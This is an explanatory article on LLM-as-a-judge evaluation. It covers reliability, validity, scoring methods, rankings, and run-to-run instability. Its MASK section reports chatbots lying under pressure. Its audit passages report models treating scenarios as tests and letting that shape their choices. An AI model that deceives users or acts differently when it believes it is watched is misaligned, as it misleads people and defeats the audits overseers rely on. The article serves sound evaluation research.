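# Using one AI model to grade another: how judge models produce scores and what those scores measure

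## What it means for one model to grade another

A large language model can grade text when given a question, one or two answers, and some criteria. It returns a score, a label or a choice between the two answers, usually with a few sentences of reasons. A model used this way is a *judge* (some papers write "evaluator model" or "autograder"), and the model whose outputs it grades is the *target*. The judge's decision on a single item is a *verdict*, and the reasons it gives are the *rationale*. *Delegated evaluation* means using a model for grading that people or a fixed test would otherwise do.

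*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for judge models: measuring how well a model performs, supplying feedback for training it, and labelling or generating data. The first use is the subject here. When a judge measures another system, the judge's reliability directly affects conclusions about that system, as *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out.

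### A judge at work on 1,000 tests of honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests how honest a chatbot is, using 1,000 public examples and 500 held-back ones. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, intending someone to accept it as true, so a model that is simply mistaken has not lied.

Each example uses a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers first give the target a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to draft a press statement for someone whom the true figure would embarrass. They then ask about the same proposition neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. They treat consistent answers as the target's belief.

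The judge reads each reply and marks which answer to the proposition, if any, the reply commits to. "All scientific evidence indicates" counts as a commitment, but "some people say" does not. Ordinary code then compares the statement made under pressure with the tested model's belief and records a lie if they differ. Ren and colleagues considered a simpler design, in which the judge decides directly whether the statement and belief match, but found it unreliable and hard to interpret.

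A run like this produces an *evaluation trace*, which contains the prompts, the verdicts and rationales, the probabilities the judge assigned to its possible next words (where the provider exposes them), the model versions, and the failed calls. Readers usually see one number per model, such as the percentage of examples on which it lied, which was 44.5% for GPT-4o, 63.0% for Grok 2, and 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

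### Why people delegate the grading

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing strings, but this does not work for a press statement, which can assert or deny a poverty rate in many different wordings. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much an output's wording overlaps with a reference answer. They do badly on open-ended text, where a good answer may share few words with the reference. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) compared several metrics with human ratings of news summaries. The simplest version of ROUGE had an average rank correlation of 0.192 with the human ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. A judge built on GPT-4 reached 0.514.

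People can grade model answers, but they are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recruited 58 expert graders, mostly graduate students, and collected about 3,000 votes on answers from six models to 80 two-part questions. Six models make 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on both parts of every question takes 2,400 comparisons. A seventh model adds another 960. A developer who wants to compare each new version of a model with its rivals would have to pay graders every time, and a judge model makes these repeated comparisons affordable.

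### From GPT-judge to alignment audits

Using one model to grade another predates the current generation of chatbots. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions and graded models' answers by hand. Because hand grading was costly, they also trained a small version of GPT-3 to do it, using roughly 22,000 labelled answers. This "GPT-judge" matched human labels 90–96% of the time on answers from models outside its training data, but they built it only for that test's questions.

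In 2023, researchers began using general-purpose models as judges with only a prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to the questions in MT-Bench, their benchmark of 80 conversations, and asked which was better. GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) and other papers still cite this result as "over 80%", but it excludes ties. With ties included, the figures for the first question of each conversation drop to 66% and 63%. The result is also not corrected for chance, and random guessing would have agreed with the experts on 50% of the untied pairs.

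Zheng and colleagues graded helpfulness and expected similar methods to work for honesty with a different prompt. MASK suggests that this was optimistic. Rewording the judge's prompt would not show what the target believed, so Ren and colleagues had to ask the target further questions.

Liu and colleagues introduced G-Eval, a GPT-4 judge, the same year and warned that it gave summaries written by GPT-3.5 higher scores than summaries written by people, even when human readers preferred the human ones.

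Leaderboards soon took up the method. Arena-Hard took 500 hard prompts from a public voting site and used GPT-4 to compare each model's answer with a fixed baseline answer, according to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). AlpacaEval and WildBench extended judge grading to instruction-following and to prompts from real users. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls judge grading the dominant way to evaluate language models. That looks right where no answer key exists and in companies that run these models in products, but it is less accurate for published benchmarks, at least up to 2024. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 17.1% used a judge for at least part of the scoring, compared with 13.0% that used human raters and 81.3% that used exact matching with a key.

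Alignment testing, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, also relies on judges. In Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, an investigator model puts the target model through simulated scenarios, and a separate judge model scores what the target did. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri divides the work the same way. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary, gives figures of 2,300 sessions per model and roughly 30 behavioral dimensions. Based on such scores, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit" and Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior.

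### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy will show 72 every time a 70-kilo person steps on it. Another scale might show 66, then 73, then 71 for the same person. The average of those readings is correct, but any single reading is unreliable.

*Reliability* is how consistently repeated measurements under the same conditions give the same result. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its *construct*, the property that the score should capture. The heavy scale is very reliable, but its reading of 72 is not a valid measure of body weight because it is wrong every time. Chehbouni and colleagues link random error to poor reliability and systematic error to poor validity. A measurement needs some reliability to be valid. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains that if a procedure gives a different result every time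 someone applies it to the same model, it cannot be measuring anything about that model.

The scale that reads two kilos heavy still ranks people correctly and shows who has lost weight, because the error cancels when readings are compared. Similarly, if a judge is equally lenient to every target, its scores still show which of two targets did better. Validity is therefore a property of a particular interpretation of the scores, not of the instrument itself. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use judges, likewise treats a measurement as valid when its scores can support an interpretation in terms of the concept under study.

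A judge's errors bias a comparison when they affect one side more than the other. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents such a case in a system of cooperating AI agents. The researchers wanted to measure falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the judge was asked about any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake could be marked as hallucinating. This miscounting varied with the experimental treatment, so it biased the comparison the experiment was designed to make. Three capable judges reproduced the error under the original scoring method, so using a stronger judge would not have helped.

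Repeating a measurement does not show whether it is valid. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality being graded unchanged, and change it when even a small edit alters that quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested both requirements on seven judges in four domains. At one setting, the judges scored 0.945 on the first requirement but only 0.319 on the second.

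### Four claims behind one number

"This model lies 44.5% of the time when pressured" sounds like a single finding. It rests on a chain of claims, each of which can fail while the ones before it hold:

1. The judge gave this verdict.
2. The output has this quality.
3. The target averages this score on this set.
4. The target has this structural property.

**The judge gave this verdict.** In the honesty test, this claim means only that the judge marked a certain reply as denying, for instance, that poverty was above 5%. Records can mostly settle whether it did, if someone kept them. Relying on them assumes that the trace links the verdict to the right prompt and judge version, and that the software extracted the verdict correctly from the judge's text. Judges do not always follow the requested format; in one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, up to 3.8% of replies broke it. Treating one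 run as *the* judge's verdict also assumes that a second run would give the same result.

A judge model may be used to decide whether an output has a particular quality, such as being a lie. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and found that their automated pipeline agreed with the hand labels 86.4% of the time. Even if the judge read every reply perfectly, the label would still depend on whether the neutral questions had revealed the target model's belief and whether that belief had survived the pressure prompt. The researchers kept wording such as "new evidence" out of the pressure prompts because it might sincerely change the target's mind. They built intent to deceive into the scenarios and did not check for it separately in each reply. Agreement between the judge and human readers does not show that these assumptions about the target and the test design are correct.

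A target model's average score on a test set depends on what someone has decided to count. MASK's headline honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a target doesn't lower its score by evading the question or by having no consistent belief to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied on 13.1% of examples and was openly honest on 13.9%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% and was openly honest on 47.6%. The headline score therefore puts the small model ahead, 86.9% to 73.4%, even though it was openly honest far less often. Similarly, a model that replied "No comment" to every TruthfulQA question would be perfectly truthful by that benchmark's definition, which is why Lin and colleagues also graded how informative the answers were.

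The measured lying rate also depends on the number of attempts. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if any of the ten replies contained one, GPT-4o's rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. If the 1,500 examples are independent draws, the sampling error on a rate near 44% is about 2.5 percentage points either way, more than the one-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 Preview. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

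**The target has this structural property.** A *structural property* is a lasting feature of the target that people infer from its outputs, such as skill in a domain or a tendency to deceive. This is the claim readers usually care about, and it goes furthest beyond the data. When the property is honesty, the claim assumes that the score doesn't just reflect something correlated with honesty, especially knowledge. On tests of truthfulness, a more capable model can look more honest simply because it knows more. MASK separates honesty from knowledge fairly well. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with the honesty score, so the honesty score is clearly not just a measure of accuracy. Some of the negative correlation comes from examples where small models had no belief to contradict, and it weakens when Ren and colleagues exclude those examples.

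The claim also assumes that the target would behave the same way elsewhere. MASK covers explicit falsehoods but not deception by omission, and its prompts can't show what a target does when it believes the situation is real. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge working from readouts of the model's internal activity concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. For Claude Opus 5, the share was 32%. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as its most aligned model "on our automated behavioral audit". That qualifier limits the claim to scores on that audit, and dropping it turns the description into a broader claim about the model.

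## How a judge produces a verdict, and what record it leaves

### One call from start to finish

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five judge models 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where a user sends one request to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer.

For each grading call, software fills in a template. A short system message describes the judge as an impartial evaluator. The main message contains the user's request, the two responses, and the question of which response serves the request better. The responses are labelled A and B, without the names of the models that wrote them. The judge must justify its verdict in at most three sentences, then end with a line reading "VERDICT: A", "VERDICT: B" or "VERDICT: TIE".

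The software sends this text to the provider with some settings. An output cap limits how many *tokens* (words or pieces of words) the judge may write. The *temperature* controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable one. Researchers can't always choose these settings. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did not support a temperature setting, so Han and Kim sent none.

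The judge writes its reply one token at a time, so it has already written the justification when it reaches the verdict. A small piece of code called a parser then extracts the verdict from the final line. Other code looks up which system wrote response A and credits that system with the win.

The prompt determines what the judge can grade. The second question of an MT-Bench conversation may ask the target model to revise its first answer. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, showed judges the second question and its answer without the first question and answer. Verdicts on those items were about twice as unstable across repeated runs, probably because the judge lacked the text it needed.

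Anthropic's Petri shows its judge the investigator's whole conversation with the target. According to Petri's *Scorer* documentation, the judge rates the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 default dimensions, such as unprompted deception and sycophancy. A few dimensions concern the audit itself, such as whether the investigator failed to set up a proper test. The judge also returns a summary, a justification and quotations from the transcript, which help readers find the relevant passages. Users can write their own dimensions, but the documentation tells them to check a sample of scores by hand, because a judge may interpret a criterion differently from the person who wrote it.

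### What the judge has to decide

A judge's simplest task is to score one answer, often from 1 to 10. This takes one call per answer, and evaluators can later compare the score with those of new models. But the scores may bunch together. In Ayyagari's runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave MT-Bench answers an average of 9.58 out of 10, which leaves little room to separate good models.

A judge that chooses between two answers doesn't need a steady scale, but this method can suit some judges better than others. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared it with scoring each answer separately on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. GPT-4o picked the preferred answer 90.5% of the time when it chose directly and 88.0% when it scored the answers separately. Smaller judges often did better with separate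 scores. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for grading, reached 81.6% with separate scores, compared with 33.4% when it chose directly without reasoning first and 75.4% when it reasoned before choosing. Asking a small judge to score both answers in the same prompt recovered much of the loss.

Either task can include a reference answer. In one prompt, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to compare the answer with the reference and to identify and correct any mistakes before giving a rating. This helps only if the reference is good. For the benchmark described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo wrote the reference answers after seeing three models' attempts, including its own, and then acted as the judge. It could therefore make a mistake in the reference and miss the same mistake when grading.

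A judge can also mark a rubric one criterion at a time. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test how well models plan language lessons. For each criterion, the judge receives the task, some context, the criterion, the target's response and an expert reference answer, and it returns pass or fail. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10, with negative weights for things a response should avoid. The task score is the sum of the weights of the passed criteria, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

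Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points and a penalty of 5 for assuming equipment that the school doesn't have. A response that meets the first two criteria, misses the third and incurs the penalty scores (10 + 6 − 5) / 20 = 0.55. The separate verdicts show which criteria added or subtracted points, which a single holistic score would not. The total can still hide serious problems, and Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that penalties are infrequent and under-represented in the headline score. The expert reference answers are also imperfect, with a pass rate of only 80.9% when teachers and other practitioners marked them against the rubric.

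### Judging each pair in both orders

Judges sometimes favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, so many researchers ask about each pair twice, swapping the order. Suppose system X is response A in the first call and response B in the second. If the verdicts are A and then B, the judge has chosen X both times and X wins. If the verdicts are A and A, the judge has chosen each system once, which Han and Kim count as a tie. They also count the result as a tie if either verdict was a tie.

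This rule prevents a judge that always picks the first answer from producing any wins, but it records a tie both when the judge finds the answers equally good and when its choice depends on their order. Han and Kim's judges ended with ties on 11.6% to 22.1% of pairs. The final label alone doesn't show which kind of tie each one was, so researchers need to keep both original verdicts.

Wang and colleagues combine the two calls differently, averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders before picking a winner, so a strong preference in one order can outweigh a weak one in the other. *Chatbot Arena* keeps the two verdicts as separate results, giving 700 comparisons from 350 prompts. Ayyagari's main experiment used only one order, with the baseline answer first, because swapping would have roughly doubled the cost of the pairwise judging. Ayyagari notes that with a single order, any preference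 for one position would not average out and could shift the win rates.

### Reading the score

Parsing free text works only if the reply contains a verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no verdict that the parser could read, compared with almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The unreadable replies hit the 4,096-token cap before reaching a verdict, although a normal justification for this prompt takes only a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the long replies to a known fault in which a model at temperature 0 repeats itself until it is cut off, probably made worse here by an unusually small reasoning allowance of 128 tokens.

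For the main study, Ayyagari therefore enforced an output format. Gemini had to return an explanation field followed by a verdict field that accepted only "A", "B" or "tie". The Claude judges had to submit the same fields through a *tool call*, a structured message that software can read directly. At least 99.8% of verdicts were then valid for every judge and benchmark. Why this worked so well is not entirely clear, since a model could still repeat itself in the explanation field until it reached the cap. Ayyagari suggests that the format constraint also steers the model away from repetition.

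Free-text replies can also be parsed reliably. Han and Kim limited the justification to three sentences, enforced no format, and had at most four parse failures per judge in 10,000 replies. Their first output cap of 300 tokens had cut off some replies, so they raised it before the main study. The 24% figure therefore applies to one judge with particular settings and is a poor estimate of how often parsing fails in general. Enforcing a format is still an easy precaution, although Ayyagari cites evidence that format restrictions can change how models perform on reasoning tasks.

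Refusals also leave gaps. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of Han and Kim's 10,000 requests. Han and Kim treated a pair as missing for a judge if either order produced a refusal or an unreadable reply. Petri instead lets users set a number of retries. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) kept invalid replies as failures and never retried them. How a study handles invalid replies can change its results. In one test of repeated rankings from the same judge, Zhu and Zhang found agreement of 0.987 among well-formed replies and 0.928 when malformed replies counted as disagreements.

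#### Using token probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some providers return these probabilities, which contain more information than the score the judge writes.

Suppose a judge grading from 1 to 5 puts a probability of 0.2 on "3", 0.5 on "4" and 0.3 on "5". The most probable token gives a score of 4. The average weighted by probability is

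0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1

For a second answer, the judge puts 0.4 on "3", 0.5 on "4" and 0.1 on "5". The top token is again 4, but the average is 3.7. The two answers tie on the top token, but the first has the higher average. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) calls the top-token reading a *hard score* and the average a *soft score*. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that hard scoring gives the same number to answers that the judge assessed differently.

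The soft score usually agrees with people better than the hard score does. Wang and colleagues found that it was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately and without reasoning first, using the soft score raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. Much of the gain comes from breaking ties. Hard scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the soft score was 72% accurate on those, compared with 50% for guessing.

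An average can still mislead, because a judge that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 gets a soft score of 3, a grade to which it gave no probability. A probability of 0.5 on "4" describes only how likely the judge was to write that token, not how likely 4 is to be the right grade.

A judge may write "YES" or "Yes", so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict, then divides each sum by the total for both verdicts. If "YES" has 0.50, "Yes" has 0.10 and "NO" has 0.30, the probability of a yes verdict is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30), or about 0.67. The division excludes the remaining 0.10, which belongs to tokens that express neither verdict. G-Eval similarly divides by the total probability of the five allowed scores, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

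Leaving out the division by the numbers' total probability can lower a score. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rate how well responses fit human values, from 0 to 100. Its printed formula multiplies each number by its probability and adds up the results, without that division. In the paper's example, a probability of 60% on 30 and 40% on 40 gives a score of 34. If a tenth of the probability went to tokens that aren't numbers, the same judgment would come out as 30.6 unless the software rescaled it. A scale from 0 to 100 also has 101 possible scores, and the commercial service examined in *Auditing the Judge* returns only the 20 most probable tokens, so it can't give a probability for every score.

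When a judge gives its reasons before its score, the probabilities it assigns to the possible scores add less information. In Wang and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, GPT-4o's probabilities were usually concentrated on one score after it had written a justification, and the average spread of its single-answer scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale of 0 to 1. Across their judges, dropping the justification improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons that used soft scores. A researcher may still want to keep the justification in the record, although it may not describe how the judge reached its verdict.

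No score range works best for every judge and dataset. Liu, James and colleagues tried five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each range worked best for at least one of them. They recommend that anyone publishing judge scores state the range, how the software extracted the score, and whether any averages came from token probabilities.

### From verdicts to a ranking

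The simplest summary of many verdicts is a *win rate*. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If a model wins 260 comparisons with a baseline, ties 60 and loses 180, its win rate is (260 + 30) / 500 = 58%.

Some benchmarks give more weight to clear wins and losses. *Chatbot Arena* describes a score from 0 to 10 in which a win earns 10 points and a tie 5, but a "significant" win or loss counts three times. A model with one significant win and two ordinary losses scores 30 / 5 = 6, above the midpoint, even though it lost two of its three comparisons.

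A win rate against one baseline says nothing directly about how two other models compare. The *Bradley-Terry model* combines results from many different pairs by giving each system a positive number, its strength. If X has strength x and Y has strength y, then

P(X beats Y) = x / (x + y)

Software looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so one strength can be set to 1. Suppose a judge prefers X to Y in 75 of 100 comparisons and Y to Z in 60 of 100. With Z at 1, Y gets 1.5, because 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60, and X gets 4.5, because 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. These strengths imply that X would beat Z in 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%, of comparisons, although the judge never compared the two.

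This prediction relies on the assumption that a single number describes each system. If the judge preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no set of strengths could reproduce all three preferences. Han and Kim fitted the model to nine systems, using data for 33 of the 36 possible pairs. They counted a tie as half a win for each side. They also added half an imaginary win to each side of every pair with data, which keeps the strength of a system that won every comparison finite.

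Sorting the systems by strength gives a ranking. *Kendall's tau* measures how similar two rankings are by checking every pair of systems. If C pairs appear in the same order in both rankings and D pairs appear in opposite orders, then, without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1 and fully reversed rankings give −1. Ayyagari uses a version called tau-b, which adjusts for ties. Han and Kim also use tau-b.

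Han and Kim compared each judge's ranking of the nine systems with the ranking from human votes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a tau of 0.889, which means that 2 of the 36 pairs were in the opposite order, since (34 − 2) / 36 = 0.889. Claude Opus 5.5 had a tau of 0.667, which means 6 reversed pairs. GPT-6 Luna had a tau of 0.167, which means 15 reversed pairs, close to the 18 that a random ranking would produce on average. Each reversed pair lowers tau by the same amount, whether it involves the top two systems or the bottom two, although someone choosing the best model may care only about the top two.

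### What a complete trace holds

Zhu and Zhang made one log entry before every call to their judges and another after it. The first entry ensures that a call leaves a record even if no reply arrives. They also stored *hashes*, which are short codes computed from a piece of data. If anyone alters the data, computing the hash again gives a different code. The table lists the fields they kept and what each can help establish later.

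| Field | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact request, with hashes | Whether two runs really asked the same thing; whether answer order, length or wording moved the verdict |
| Raw response, with a hash | Whether the parser read the verdict correctly; whether the rationale fits it; how close the decision was, if the request asked for token probabilities |
| Times before and after the call | Whether verdicts changed over hours or days |
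| Model name and system fingerprint returned by the provider | Whether one version of the judge graded everything, which matters when comparing judges |
| Token counts and finish reason | Whether the judge ran out of room before giving a verdict |
| HTTP status (the server's success or error code) and retry count | Whether failed calls are missing, or software repeated them until one succeeded |
| Response headers, without passwords or keys | Whether the provider was limiting requests |

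The recorded request must be the one the provider received. In one of Zhu and Zhang's runs, the code appeared to turn off the judge's reasoning, but the setting was missing from the request. All 100 replies hit the token limit, and none contained a usable verdict.

Besides these fields, each call needs an identifier linking it to the test item, the target and its version, and the order of the answers. If the human labels carry the same identifier, researchers can use them to estimate the judge's error rates and correct its scores. Researchers also need the target's full output to check whether a verdict measures honesty or supports a claim about the target's general tendencies.

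After their analysis, Han and Kim downloaded all 60,000 replies again from the providers, matched them to their requests, and found no mismatches. Even with a complete log, a judge may not give the same verdict again. When Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests again, unchanged, a day later, 22 came back with a different ranking, although the model name, fingerprint and finish reason were the same.

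## Does the same judge give the same verdict twice?

The judge in Zhu and Zhang's test varied about as much within a day as it did overnight, so the 22 rankings that changed overnight do not necessarily mean that the provider had altered it. Zhu and Zhang checked this by sending the same 100 requests in five sessions a day on two days. Two sessions typically agreed on 80.5% of the rankings when they were on the same day and 80.0% when they were on different days. In a longer round over five days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. Across judges from four providers, typical same-day agreement on the same test ranged from 74% to 88%.

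### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Even at temperature 0, identical requests can get different replies. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010.

A language model computes a very large number of sums for each token. Providers process many users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware splits up the sums. This barely changes a token's probability, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is more probable. The judge then continues from a different token, and the verdict may change too.

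Ayyagari lists this as one of three possible causes of unstable verdicts. Another is routing. Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch. The third is that providers spread requests over different generations of hardware. Ayyagari calls all three hypothesised because a customer can't see the batch, the routing or the machine.

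Zhu and Zhang ran an open-weight judge on their own server, where they could control the load. When the server handled one request at a time, 1.28% of well-formed repeated rankings differed. With eight other streams of requests running, 10.75% differed, close to the 12% for the steadiest of the four commercial services. Load therefore caused most of the variation on that server. It may do the same on commercial services, but they don't claim to have shown this. The mechanism is unclear, because they had switched on a mode meant to stop the other requests in a batch from affecting the output. Either the mode missed some operations or load affects the output in another way.

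A judge can change its verdict even when the provider's version information stays the same. OpenAI's system fingerprint took 19 different values in one day of testing, and replies with the same fingerprint agreed no more often (85.4%) than replies with different ones (88.4%). DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but its judge repeated only 88% of its rankings.

### Unstable verdicts, stable rankings

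Ayyagari measured how much this affects leaderboards. Four judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed baseline answer, on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard and the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. They also scored answers to MT-Bench. Each judge repeated everything ten times at temperature 0 on the same saved answers, so any change came from the judging.

An item's *flip rate* is the share of pairs of runs in which the verdicts differ. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so if seven runs pick A and three pick B, the verdicts differ in 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, a flip rate of 47%. The table gives the average over all items. MT-Bench has no head-to-head verdicts, so its column shows how often the model in the lead changed between two models on an opening question.

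| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

Most items never flipped. Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and its flip rate on those was 39.6%. Multiplying the two gives the overall 4.9%. The rate of about 40% is weak evidence about Gemini in particular, because all four judges had rates between 34% and 40% on the head-to-head items where their verdicts changed. The rate also depends on the number of runs. If every split from 9–1 to 1–9 were equally common, the average would be 40.7%, and with five runs instead of ten it would be 50%. The judges differed mainly in how many items had changing verdicts.

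Haiku may look steadier than it is because Ayyagari did not turn off caching, in which a provider returns a stored reply instead of running the model again. Any caching would reduce the measured flip rates, so they are lower bounds, and the reduction may be larger for some judges than for others.

Despite these flips, Gemini's top model, top three and top five stayed the same in all ten Arena-Hard runs. A rough calculation shows why. If an item comes out as a win with probability p and otherwise as a loss, two runs differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. A flip rate of 5% therefore means an average variance of 0.025 per item. If the flips on different items are independent, the win rate over 500 items has a variance of 0.025 / 500, which is a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. That is too little to reorder models that are several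 points apart.

Models with similar win rates can still swap places between runs. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and Gemini reversed their order in four of ten runs. The Sonnet judges were less stable near the top of the rankings. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51% of the pairs of runs. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of pairs, because two models were almost tied for fifth place and a few changed verdicts could swap them. Each of the four judges kept the same top model in every run.

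#### Too few prompts to separate neighbours

A ranking that is the same on every run may still depend on which prompts the benchmark contains. Another 500 prompts of the same kind would give somewhat different win rates. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error from 500 prompts is about 2.2 points, three times the variation between runs in the calculation above. Some of this sampling error cancels when two models answer the same prompts, but often not enough to distinguish models with adjacent ranks.

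Ayyagari tested this by *bootstrapping*, which here meant drawing 500 prompts at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the ranking of the ten models from one run per prompt. Ayyagari repeated this 20,000 times and counted a pair of neighbouring models as unresolved if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the draws. With Gemini as judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved on Arena-Hard and four on AlpacaEval 2.

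When Ayyagari averaged each prompt's ten verdicts to remove the variation between runs, the counts stayed at six and four. Across all seven completed combinations of judge and benchmark, the judge's inconsistency added only one unresolved pair. Running the judge again would do little to resolve these pairs, but adding prompts would help. The counts also depend on which models are compared, since ten models of very different ability would leave fewer pairs unresolved.

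Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times for a published leaderboard and treating adjacent entries as tied when the bootstrap can't separate them. The study reused saved answers, so it probably understates the instability of a full evaluation. When a benchmark generates new answers each time, differences between those answers add variation.

### A preregistered test that failed

Zhu and Zhang got much worse results. They *preregistered* their tests, meaning they fixed the pass marks before collecting the data, and their judges failed two of the tests by a wide margin.

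For the earlier test, a model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge saw the problem and part of one solution, and estimated the probability that the final answer would be correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked each problem's four solutions by these probabilities, repeated the measurement on a tenth of the problems, and compared the rankings using *Spearman's correlation*, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The median correlation was 0.400, below the 0.90 they required.

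The probabilities were quite stable, with a median change of only 0.007, but the solutions were nearly tied. In the typical group, the two closest probabilities differed by about 0.0000000003, so a change of 0.007 could easily reorder those solutions. In 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong, which left little to rank.

The pass mark was also stricter than it looks. With four items and no ties, swapping two neighbours lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.8, with no possible value in between. A median of 0.90 therefore required identical rankings in at least half of the groups. A correlation of 0.4 results when one solution moves two places.

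In the overnight test, 78 of 100 rankings came back unchanged, against a pass mark of 99%. The judge ranked ten solutions in one reply, and a single swap anywhere counted as a failure. Half of the 22 changed rankings had only two neighbouring solutions swapped. The top solution stayed the same in 95 of 100 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. On that last measure the judge looks steadier than Gemini, which flipped about 5% of its head-to-head verdicts, although the tasks are too different for a proper comparison. Most of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what they counted as a change and how close the candidates were.

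Averaging worked for Ayyagari's leaderboard because most of the models really did differ, but it didn't work for the four-solution test. Zhu and Zhang simulated up to 500 samples for each measurement, which would take 748,000 calls, and none of 500 simulated repetitions reached the pass mark. More than a third of the groups contained exact ties, which more sampling can't put in the right order. Combining rankings did help with ten solutions. In another simulation, combining five rankings at a time raised exact agreement to 98%, and combining nine raised it to 99.9%.

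Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their choice of problems produced the near-ties. They advise running a small pilot to measure the judge's variation and the typical gap between candidates before setting a pass mark. A pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that neither pass mark was reachable.

### Severity and new versions

A judge can give nearly the same score each time and still be much harsher than another judge. Researchers who study human examiners call this harshness *severity*. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it by having 12 judges mark 2,377 student essays at least three times each, although one judge became unavailable before the English essays. The set included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has a scale from 0 to 1,000.

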